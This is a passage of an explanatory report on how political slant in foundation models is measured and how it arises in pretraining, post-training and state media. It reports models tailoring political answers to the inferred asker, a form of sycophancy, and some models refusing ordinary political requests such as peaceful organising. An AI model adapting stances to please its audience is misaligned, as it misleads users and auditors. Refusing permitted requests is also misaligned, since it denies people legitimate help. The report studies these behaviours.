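# How the slants of foundation models reach the public through search, agents and apps

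## What a model's slant is and how it is measured

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence model, trained on broad data, that companies use to build many separate products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Foundation models also run inside search engines, writing tools and customer-service chatbots that may carry another company's name. A slant is a systematic lean in the claims, emphasis or omissions in a model's output, relative to a stated comparison such as a country's voters, a body of experts or another source. Most research on slant is about politics, and most of that is about the United States.

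Several stages lie between the text a model learns from and what the public believes. A developer gathers training data, largely from the web, and uses it to produce a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text. Post-training, on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, turns this model into an assistant. An application maker then builds the assistant into a product, usually adding a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the user's words and that the user normally does not see. Many applications also retrieve documents for the model to use in its answer (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Some are agents, in which the model chooses and carries out a series of steps such as searches and drafts. Each reader takes in or ignores the application's answer, and the public is made up of many such readers. Pass-through is the share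 of a slant at one stage that researchers can still measure at the next.

Suppose train drivers go on strike and a commuter asks a search engine why. The engine shows a four-sentence summary above the links. The web text used to train the model may contain more editorials against strikes than union newsletters, or the reverse. The people who compared answers during post-training may have preferred ones that sounded sympathetic to workers. The system prompt may forbid opinions, and the three news pages the engine fetched may all rely on the rail company's press release. The commuter reads only the first sentence or two and repeats what they say at work. A slant can enter at any of these stages and disappear at any later one, so a measurement at one stage is weak evidence of the slant at the next.

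It also matters whether the model was instructed to take a side. Default slant is the slant it shows without such an instruction. Steering means instructing it to argue for or adopt a side, usually in the system prompt.

### Four forms of slant, and the comparison each one needs

The summary of the strike could contain a false statement, such as that the union rejected an offer it had accepted. It could take a stance by calling the strike justified. It could keep to accurate facts but frame them as a story about stranded passengers or about wages that lag behind prices. The slant could also lie in salience, which is how often and how prominently a topic, party or claim appears, whatever the text says about it. For example, the summary could put the drivers' complaint about safety first, put it last or leave it out.

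A false statement can be compared with the record of what happened, which both sides of the dispute would normally accept. For the other forms of slant, somebody has to choose the comparison. A stance in favour of the strike may be to the left of one electorate and in the middle of another. A framing can be called slanted only in comparison with another way of telling the same story. If an answer has four sentences, the union's fair share of them could be half, or it could match the union's share of press coverage or of public support.

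There is no agreed definition of "neutral" from which to measure a model's slant. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, revised August 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues note that bias in statistics means distance from a true value, and that politics has no such value. They therefore describe where a model's expressed positions lie in relation to people's. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, likewise holds in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that contested political issues have no ground truth. Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that many scholars go further and regard the middle as a position too, one that tends to favour the stronger side.

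Results from outside the United States show how much a model's measured slant depends on the comparison chosen. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) compared some 148,000 texts, which six models produced across 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish issues, with the parties' positions in that autumn's election campaign. Five of the models mostly landed near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok differed from the rest on migration, crime and gender. Models from the same families regularly come out left of centre when compared with American voters.

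A left-right scale may also be the wrong tool altogether. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians from ruling and opposition blocs in 23 countries and recorded whether nine models supported or opposed each post. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. A questionnaire about taxes and abortion would not detect this consistent lean.

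A quick check overlooks slant in framing and salience. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 people put election questions to ChatGPT in their own accounts in the last days before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Two AI judges, from different companies, scored every answer for partisan slant. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Answers to the same questions did differ slightly in slant, seemingly because of what they emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly differed.

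### Questionnaires and voting records

The most common way to measure slant is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, which is often used, has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It converts the answers into an economic and a social coordinate, each between −10 and +10. The test takes little effort to run and repeat, but it measures only the views a model states, and it forces a choice on a model that might otherwise have set out both sides.

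Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the test's unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 random answer sheets. Only 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate, against 43 for the social one, and each economic item counts more than twice as heavily. They then tested eight models in 14 languages under 300 combinations of wording, language and answer format. Most models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format each changed the result considerably. Scores near the centre of the compass are also hard to interpret, because a model that answers at random, or always picks the first option, scores exactly zero once the researchers average over shuffled answer orders. Several of the smallest models scored near zero, which could equally reflect moderate answers or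 answers that depended little on the question.

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put survey questions to six models and varied one sentence introducing the asker. On the 500 questions that most divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77% of the time when the asker was not identified. That range fell to 14 to 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85 to 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked which answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time. In a separate test, they described the asker as a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time.

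They conclude that an audit partly records how the model adjusts its answers to a presumed academic. This seems right, but some of the asymmetry must arise because a model already near the Democratic end has little room to move further. Another of their checks limits the conclusion. On the 30 most divisive questions, an asker who claimed to be an ordinary American or a retiree got answers only about 0.03 to the right of the default, on a distance scale where the conservative Republican produced a shift of 0.47. So the left lean does not depend on a presumed academic asker, but it goes away when the asker is openly conservative.

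Political scientists have traditionally measured ideology differently, by using votes. A statistical procedure places people closer together on a scale the more similarly they vote, and nobody has to label the bills as left or right beforehand. Aldahoul and colleagues placed 43 models on such scales beside real people. They told each model to pretend in turn to be a member of the House of Representatives voting on 1,221 bills, a Supreme Court justice deciding 1,749 cases, and a voter answering 46 policy questions. The questions came from the 2022 round of the Cooperative Election Study, which 60,000 Americans had answered.

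Compared with the legislators, the models look moderate on the main partisan dimension, where they are spread across the gap between the parties, but they are liberal on a second dimension that political scientists associate with civil rights. They also look fairly moderate compared with the justices. Every model is to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, but most agree about equally often with Democratic and Republican appointees. Compared with the voters, all the models are on the Democratic side. GPT-4o and a few others are considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat, and even the most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, are only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

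The three comparisons differ in more than where they put the centre, because they also rank the models differently. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, is among the most conservative on bills and among the most liberal on survey questions, and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE is the reverse. Aldahoul and colleagues explain that a survey question names a policy, whereas the description of a bill or a court case rarely reveals which side is the conservative one, so the models' votes scatter. On court cases the typical model sided with each party's bloc about half the time, which fits this explanation. The researchers call the votes on bills evenly split too, but the variance they report implies that closer to four votes in five went with the same party. Even so, some of the models' apparent moderation compared with judges and legislators is probably noise that averages out near the middle, and the comparison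 with voters is the better guide to what a model will favour when the policy is clear.

That comparison also has a weakness, because the models had to answer in a single word. Rewording the request changed the answers little. Agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, several models refused to take a position when the request addressed them as a language model instead of a voter. Positions also varied by issue in ways the averages don't show. Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion and a strongly conservative one on policing. Across all models and issues, roughly half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The same researchers compared pretrained and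 post-trained versions of three models and found that much of this lean appears only after post-training.

Questionnaires are a popular way to measure a model's slant, but their scores may not predict how it behaves on other tasks. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) found no statistically significant relation between models' questionnaire scores and their errors in classifying texts for political bias.

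### Readers' ratings

In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford measured slant by asking readers to judge it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs. For each pair, the readers said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and in which direction. The study collected 180,126 ratings (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

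Readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, with a perceived lean four times that of Google's, and those of Elon Musk's xAI the second most. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average indistinguishable from neutral. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives scores for two models, on a scale where negative numbers mean a lean towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, with a perceived Democratic slant on 27 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with a perceived slant towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and towards neither on 21.

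This method can detect framing and omission, which a multiple-choice test cannot. For example, when asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition would promote fairness and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated the answer as left-leaning.

The ratings partly reflect the raters' politics, since Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats. But Democrats also perceived a left lean in the models of seven of the eight companies, so partisanship can explain part of the size of the effect but not its direction. A more serious problem is that perception is a poor test of accuracy. An answer may look balanced because the reader does not know what it leaves out, and a true statement may look partisan, as Hall concedes. The results also go out of date quickly. In a repeat run in late summer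 2025, which Hall describes in Free Systems, Grok had become the most left-slanted of the major models, and only Gemini had no noticeable left lean.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried to reduce slant by instructing the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides", and readers found them less slanted and of higher quality. Readers also said that they trusted these answers more and would be more likely to use the model again. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, perceived slant fell most among Republicans. Application developers can evidently reduce a model's default slant easily, at least as readers perceive it. Hedging words alone could explain part of the improvement, so it is unclear whether the instruction also changed which facts the models selected.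 Hall adds that a habit of neutrality may quietly favour the status quo.

The models could produce a more neutral answer on request, but Grimmer told Fox Business that they could not assess bias the way the human respondents did. Hall cites this in criticizing Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both published studies that used their own models to judge the slant of their products.

### Replayed conversations

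A third approach uses real user questions. Aldahoul and colleagues searched a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, picked out 1,019 political ones, and sent the user's first substantive question to five newer models. Three AI judges then labelled each answer, including ChatGPT's original one, as conservative, liberal or neutral. They were not told which model had written it. A label counted if at least two judges chose it. All three judges gave usable labels for 883 conversations. The net lean in the table is the percentage of liberal answers minus the percentage of conservative ones.

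| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

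Nearly every model gave neutral answers at least two thirds of the time. The models leaned in the same direction as they did on the survey questions, but much less strongly. This is presumably a more realistic picture, since they were free to answer at length. Net lean can mislead, though, because a model that is always neutral gets the same score as one that errs equally in both directions. Grok's net lean is close to that of the original ChatGPT, but Grok gave more conservative answers than any other model, along with plenty of liberal ones.

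The conversations are real but not typical. Sixty-six of the prompts asked for alternative histories involving the Nazis, and the judges labelled 59.4% of Grok's answers to those as conservative. These answers appear to make up about a third of all the conservative labels Grok received. The models might well have ranked differently in a sample of conversations with people who wanted to understand a ballot measure.

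The AI judges' average agreement was 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, which is modest even allowing for kappa's tendency to run low when most answers fall into one category. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, each of which had also supplied one of the six answers, although the paper describes them as laboratories not represented among the models under test. Human checks on AI judges are still rare and small. Osman and colleagues had people review their judge's verdicts on 35 cases. The judge was right about 31 of the direct replies and 28 of the comments written to accompany a quoted post, an error rate of 11 to 20%. That is larger than several of the gaps in the table, but it would distort the ranking only if the errors favoured one side or one model.

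### Tests of 2026 models

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the Westwood, Grimmer and Hall questions to newer models and limited each answer to 30 words. Schaul, the reporter, coded by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90%. The Decoder adds that Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of cases and only the left-leaning side in the other 43%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its one-sided answers were still more often left-leaning than right-leaning. OpenAI said that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that people do not normally use Claude this way. Anthropic's objection has some force, because 30 words leave little room for a counter-argument and the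 limit may turn a mild preference into a one-sided answer. However, Gemini's answers usually included both sides within the same limit.

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, both with web search switched on, whom to vote for in 479 American races, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok chose the Republican in 92%, excluding refusals. With refusals included, GPT named a Democrat in 1,082 of 1,437 attempts (75%) and Grok named a Republican in 952 (66%), based on counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the test. Both models usually favored the same party even in districts that leaned heavily the other way. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's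 *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

Grok's left-leaning arguments in June and its Republican choices in October are compatible. They come from different versions of the model, and arguing about the death penalty is a different task from naming a candidate, especially when the model has just searched the web for one. Convovo also ran the races with search switched off and the candidates' names and parties listed in the question. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo changed two things at once, its test cannot separate their effects on Grok's refusals. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the original question.

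## How training gives a model its slant

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage can add a different kind of slant. In pretraining, claims and wordings that recur in the training text become more likely in the model's output. Post-training uses far fewer examples, but they can change the stance and tone of an answer, and whether the model answers at all. Companies rarely disclose the training data for their commercial models, so the direct evidence comes from open models, and researchers have to test the commercial ones by examining their answers.

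### The lean of the training text

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the data behind three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their training sets do not overlap. Since these datasets are too large to classify in full, the researchers set aside code and mathematics, drew uniform random samples of 500,000 documents from OLMo's main pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the others, and dropped documents not in English. Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The researchers used Gemma's label when the two models gave opposite leans, and counted a document as leaning if only one model labelled it that way. The neutral group contained balanced political texts and all non-political ones, such as sports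 reports and chemistry texts.

About 5% of the pretraining documents had a political lean. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in the pretraining data and considerably higher in the post-training data.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
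| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preferences between answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

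The labels probably make the imbalance in the table look smaller than it is. On 2,923 news articles that human annotators had already rated, the two models together identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and often labelled the rest neutral. As a second check, Ceron and colleagues counted articles from news outlets with a known lean and found that 80 to 86% came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list count as left-leaning, so an equal number of articles from every outlet would already have given 79%.

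Heavier filtering did little to change the balance. OLMo's developers spent the last tenth of their pretraining computation on Dolmino 3, a more heavily filtered dataset whose ratio is close to that of the main corpus. A one-to-one ratio is not an obvious target. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what their data contain, but do not argue for equal numbers.

To compare the training text with the models' behaviour, the researchers measured stances on eight policy issues, including the welfare state, migration, and law and order. They scored a dataset's stance on each issue as (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents in favour and O the number against, so scores run from −1 to +1. For the models, they used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They presented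 each statement in six versions, including one negated and one with its meaning reversed, under 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 per statement. Over seven pairings of dataset and model, the correlation between the dataset's eight scores and those of the model trained on it averaged 0.88.

This number is weak evidence that the text caused the stances. It rests on only eight points, so the uncertainty is wide, with a 95% confidence interval for Falcon of 0.46 to 0.98. The choice of issues is a bigger problem. Support is the left-wing position on four of them (welfare, the environment, minority rights and international cooperation) and the right-wing position on the other four. In every dataset, supporting documents outnumbered opposing ones on each of the first four issues, and opposing documents outnumbered supporting ones on each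 of the other four. The stances of any model that leans left fairly evenly will therefore correlate strongly with any of these datasets, even if the model learned nothing about particular issues from them.

The document counts in the paper's appendix show how much of the correlation this could explain. A dummy model that scored +1 on all four left-wing positions and −1 on all four right-wing ones would have a correlation of about 0.91 with Falcon's pretraining corpus, slightly higher than Falcon's own. The pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association. Establishing a cause would require changing the training text and testing whether the model changes with it.

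### State media as a test case

In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues made such a change for one kind of slant, favourable treatment of a government. They report six studies, five of them about China. Each study's result could be explained in another way, so their case rests on how well the results fit together.

The broadest study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so one government's media policy can affect much of the text in that language. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries, their leaders and their institutions, in both the national language and English. They then used a language model to judge which of the two answers was more favourable to the country. The less press freedom a country had, the more often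 the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. The pattern did not hold for questions in the same languages about the United States or China, so a generally warmer tone in some languages does not explain it. The finding is still a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many other ways.

For China, the researchers compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from web pages, with two sets of articles. About 531,000 were newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences that one had probably copied from the other, or both from a common source. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents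 that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter on those sites' web addresses would miss the rest.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) did count by web address in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched FineWeb, another large collection of web text for training, for pages from state media outlets. These pages made up only 0.2% of the Chinese text. The two results are compatible, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, though the datasets and lists of outlets differ. State media's share is far higher in languages with less text online.

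| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from outlets under government control |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% |

As the Norwegian row shows, state media in this count include public broadcasters with editorial independence. In English, state media of both kinds supply just 0.2 to 0.6% of pages, but government-controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after 2024 to independent publishers, who began blocking the programs that collect web text while controlled outlets mostly did not. They applied the 2025 list of controlled outlets to every year, which exaggerates the trend somewhat; with the 2022 list, the share rises from 33 to 82%. Publishers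 who withhold their articles from AI companies may thus be increasing the share of government-controlled material, both in training data and in the pages that search-based applications retrieve.

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had learned from such text, since its presence in open datasets does not prove that they had. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished the state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and compared the models' continuations with the real endings. The models reproduced between 3 and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. They were almost certainly trained on this material, though a model can memorize a phrase without adopting its point of view.

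To address that gap, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version received scripted news, another unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third ordinary Chinese web pages. All versions then went through the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the model without the extra pretraining.

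After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. But the other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable overall, so part of the effect comes from Chinese-language text in general, and only the difference between the sets can be attributed to the scripts. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

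This is the only one of the six studies that changes the training text, so it is the best evidence that the text causes the slant. But it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial model. The Chinese documents were all of one kind and came at the end of pretraining, and text used late in training tends to influence a model more. In practice, such documents are scattered among billions of others.

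The remaining two studies looked for the same effect in commercial models. If text in a language mainly affects answers in that language, a model's answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would give. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figures for the questions about China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so the effect appeared more often in the larger model of each family. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

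These percentages record how often one answer is more favourable than the other, so a high percentage could reflect many slight differences. Törnberg and Schimmel's results, described above, also suggest a rival explanation. They show that models adjust their political answers to the person who seems to be asking, and a question in Chinese strongly suggests who that person is. The audits cannot rule this out, although it would not readily explain why the gap between languages widens as press freedom falls. The audits ran between November 2023 and February 2025, on models that companies have since replaced. Waight and colleagues report that they repeated the memory test, the Chinese and English comparison and the 37-country study on the newest models before publication and got the same results.

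### What post-training changes

OLMo's post-training data contain proportionally fewer political documents than its pretraining corpus, but those documents lean further left. This is true of both the example answers and the preferences between answers. On five of the eight issues, the example answers also take a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text. Some of the political documents belong to clusters with keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful", and appear to be meant to teach the model how to handle demeaning requests. If so, a developer may give a model a political lean while intending only to make it considerate.

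Aldahoul and colleagues put survey questions to the pretrained and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and placed the answers on the same scale as American voters'. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats average about −3.1 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Pretrained Falcon and Qwen came within about a point of voters who side with neither party, while pretrained Llama was already at −1.73, between the weak and the strong Democrats. After post-training, all three were near −2.75. Qwen had moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. On the 2024 questions, the shifts were 1.6 to 3.0 points. The researchers conclude that post-training introduces or substantially amplifies the lean, and that it does not come mainly from the pretraining data.

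This seems to contradict Ceron and colleagues, who think that pretraining already establishes the match between data and model. The two teams tested different models, one with European voting-advice statements and the other with American survey questions, so some disagreement would be unsurprising. They also measured different things. A correlation doesn't depend on the overall strength of a model's stances, so it would be the same if all eight were a tenth as strong. A pretrained model can therefore follow the pattern of its training text closely and still land near the centre of a scale that adds up its answers. OLMo fits this description. Its pretrained version takes the same sides as the later versions, but more weakly, and has no significant stance on two of the eight issues.

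Pretrained models are also bad at answering surveys, because they have learned to continue a text and may not treat a question as something to answer. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its pretrained version answered "Support" to everything when that option came first and "Oppose" to everything when the order was reversed. The other three usually gave the same answer in both orders. Reversing the order would not reveal a tendency to agree, however. A model with that tendency would answer "Support" in either order, to liberal and conservative proposals alike, and end up near the centre with an even mix of positions. Aldahoul and colleagues found an even mix in the pretrained versions, while the post-trained ones were about as consistent as strong partisans. Ceron and colleagues partly guarded against this tendency by including negated and reversed statements,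 though Pythia still gave many invalid answers.

The shift of 1 to 3.4 points may therefore combine a move to the left with a new ability to answer the question. Both sets of results suggest that post-training makes a model's lean stronger and more consistent, often in a direction the model already had. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training properly, a researcher would have to put one pretrained model through several versions of post-training that differ only in their political balance, and neither team did this.

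The benchmark of politicians' posts by Osman and colleagues offers a partial check, since it includes three more matched pairs: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They asked each version about the same posts in five wordings and allowed "neutral" and "not sure" as answers. Post-training made all three models answer "neutral" more often, with the share rising from 0 to 11.4% for Llama, from 3.1 to 22.1% for Gemma and from 5.1 to 16.2% for Qwen. With neutral and unsure answers excluded, agreement between the five wordings rose by 3.8 points for Llama and 7.3 for Qwen, and hardly changed for Gemma. Osman and colleagues do not report whether post-training moved the models left or right.

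The gain in consistency is much smaller than the one in the survey results, but it goes in the same direction for two of the three models. The neutral answers are more interesting, because they suggest that post-training teaches a model to avoid taking sides, as well as which side to take when it has to choose. A survey that accepts only "Support" or "Oppose" can measure only which side the model chooses, so the shift that Aldahoul and colleagues measured probably overstates the change in what users see.

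Post-training can also teach a model which requests to decline, and a government can influence those refusals directly instead of through the media. Chinese rules require providers of AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models requests that were identical except for the country concerned. Chinese-developed models refused requests about China substantially more often than requests about foreign or fictional places. Refusals depended more on whether a request would help people organize than on whether it criticized the government, and the models were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilize people peacefully in the government's support. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which tolerates a good deal of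 criticism but suppresses calls to gather.

Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether the refusals come from training or from filters that the provider runs around the model. The difference matters for pass-through because a filter stays with the provider's own service, while behaviour learned in training is carried in every copy of the model. They also found the gap between China and other countries in open models, which anyone can run without the provider's service. This suggests that training causes at least part of the gap.

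### How developers measure and reduce slant

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests for political bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes both and proposes a third. OpenAI's test scores single answers for five techniques that can bias them. Anthropic's test gives a model paired requests from opposite sides of a dispute, and counts the pair as even-handed if the model helps with both, or declines both when the request is unacceptable. A test of single answers can miss a model that helps one side more, because each answer may be defensible by itself.

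Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, report that GPT-5.5, when asked to attack Christianity, produced a critique with ten headings, from the cover-up of abuse to political authoritarianism. When asked to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a shorter critique of particular laws and movements. To look for such differences systematically, the researchers built 50 pairs of topics with similar roles on the left and the right, such as socialism and capitalism or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked models to argue for and against each topic.

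A language model then gave two scores. For "sentiment consistency", it compared the two answers in a pair for uneven framing, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and unrepresentative examples. For "helpfulness consistency", it rated how useful each answer was. The researchers wanted both scores because a model can easily satisfy either one alone. It could treat the sides alike by hedging about everything, which would make it useless, or be helpful to everyone by writing whatever propaganda they request.

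The scores can differ greatly from those on Anthropic's test. GPT-5.5 was even-handed in 90% of Anthropic's pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%, but their sentiment consistency was 38.0% and 40.5%. So the models mostly give both sides the same amount of help but present them differently. Phan and colleagues also tried a system prompt that Anthropic published for making Claude more even-handed. With it, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness fell by about as much, which suggests Claude had become more cautious.

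They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to do well on both scores at once, using roughly 500 prompts for each. For each topic in the framing half of the training, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer as reference points. It then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 to 5 between them, and the reward was highest at 3, the midpoint. They multiplied this reward by one for helpfulness, so a balanced but empty answer received little or nothing. The other half of the training rewarded only helpfulness.

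| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Training on a thousand prompts raised Qwen, a small model, above every commercial model in the comparison. The result on Anthropic's test is the most convincing because its requests differ substantially from the training prompts. GPT-5.5 judged the two consistency scores, so the model used to train Qwen did not also grade it, and the ranking of models stayed the same under other judges. Still, a score of 61.5% leaves plenty of uneven framing. "Helpfulness consistency" is also a misleading name, since Phan and colleagues calculate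 it as the average usefulness of all the answers, and a model that refused every request from both sides would score close to zero despite being perfectly consistent.

The larger difficulty is how the training defines balance. It treats the midpoint between two answers by Gemini as the ideal, so if Gemini's left-leaning answers are milder than its right-leaning ones, the model will learn to treat a point right of centre as the middle. Phan and colleagues checked the reference answers for this, but have not yet tried any written by people. The method also assumes that the two topics in a pair deserve similar treatment, so an accurate model could lose points for reporting evidence that favours one side. Finally, the topics come from American and other Western politics. Each test is also a single exchange, so neither the training nor the score would account for a slant that appears only over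 a long conversation.

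## What survives fine-tuning and distillation

A company that needs its own model rarely trains one from scratch. It can instead fine-tune a foundation model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as customers' past questions with good replies. Fine-tuning may change all of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), only those in its last layer, or a small set of added weights. Another option is distillation, in which a student model, usually a smaller one, is trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The student can be trained on the teacher's finished text or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word.

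The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that stereotypes and other slanted associations in a foundation model persist after the model is adapted and affect how it does its new task. If this is right, a political lean in one foundation model would reappear in whatever companies build from it. Most tests were done before 2025 on models that are tiny by current standards. They also mostly concern gender, religion or objects in photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about political slant.

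### Fine-tuning data against upstream bias

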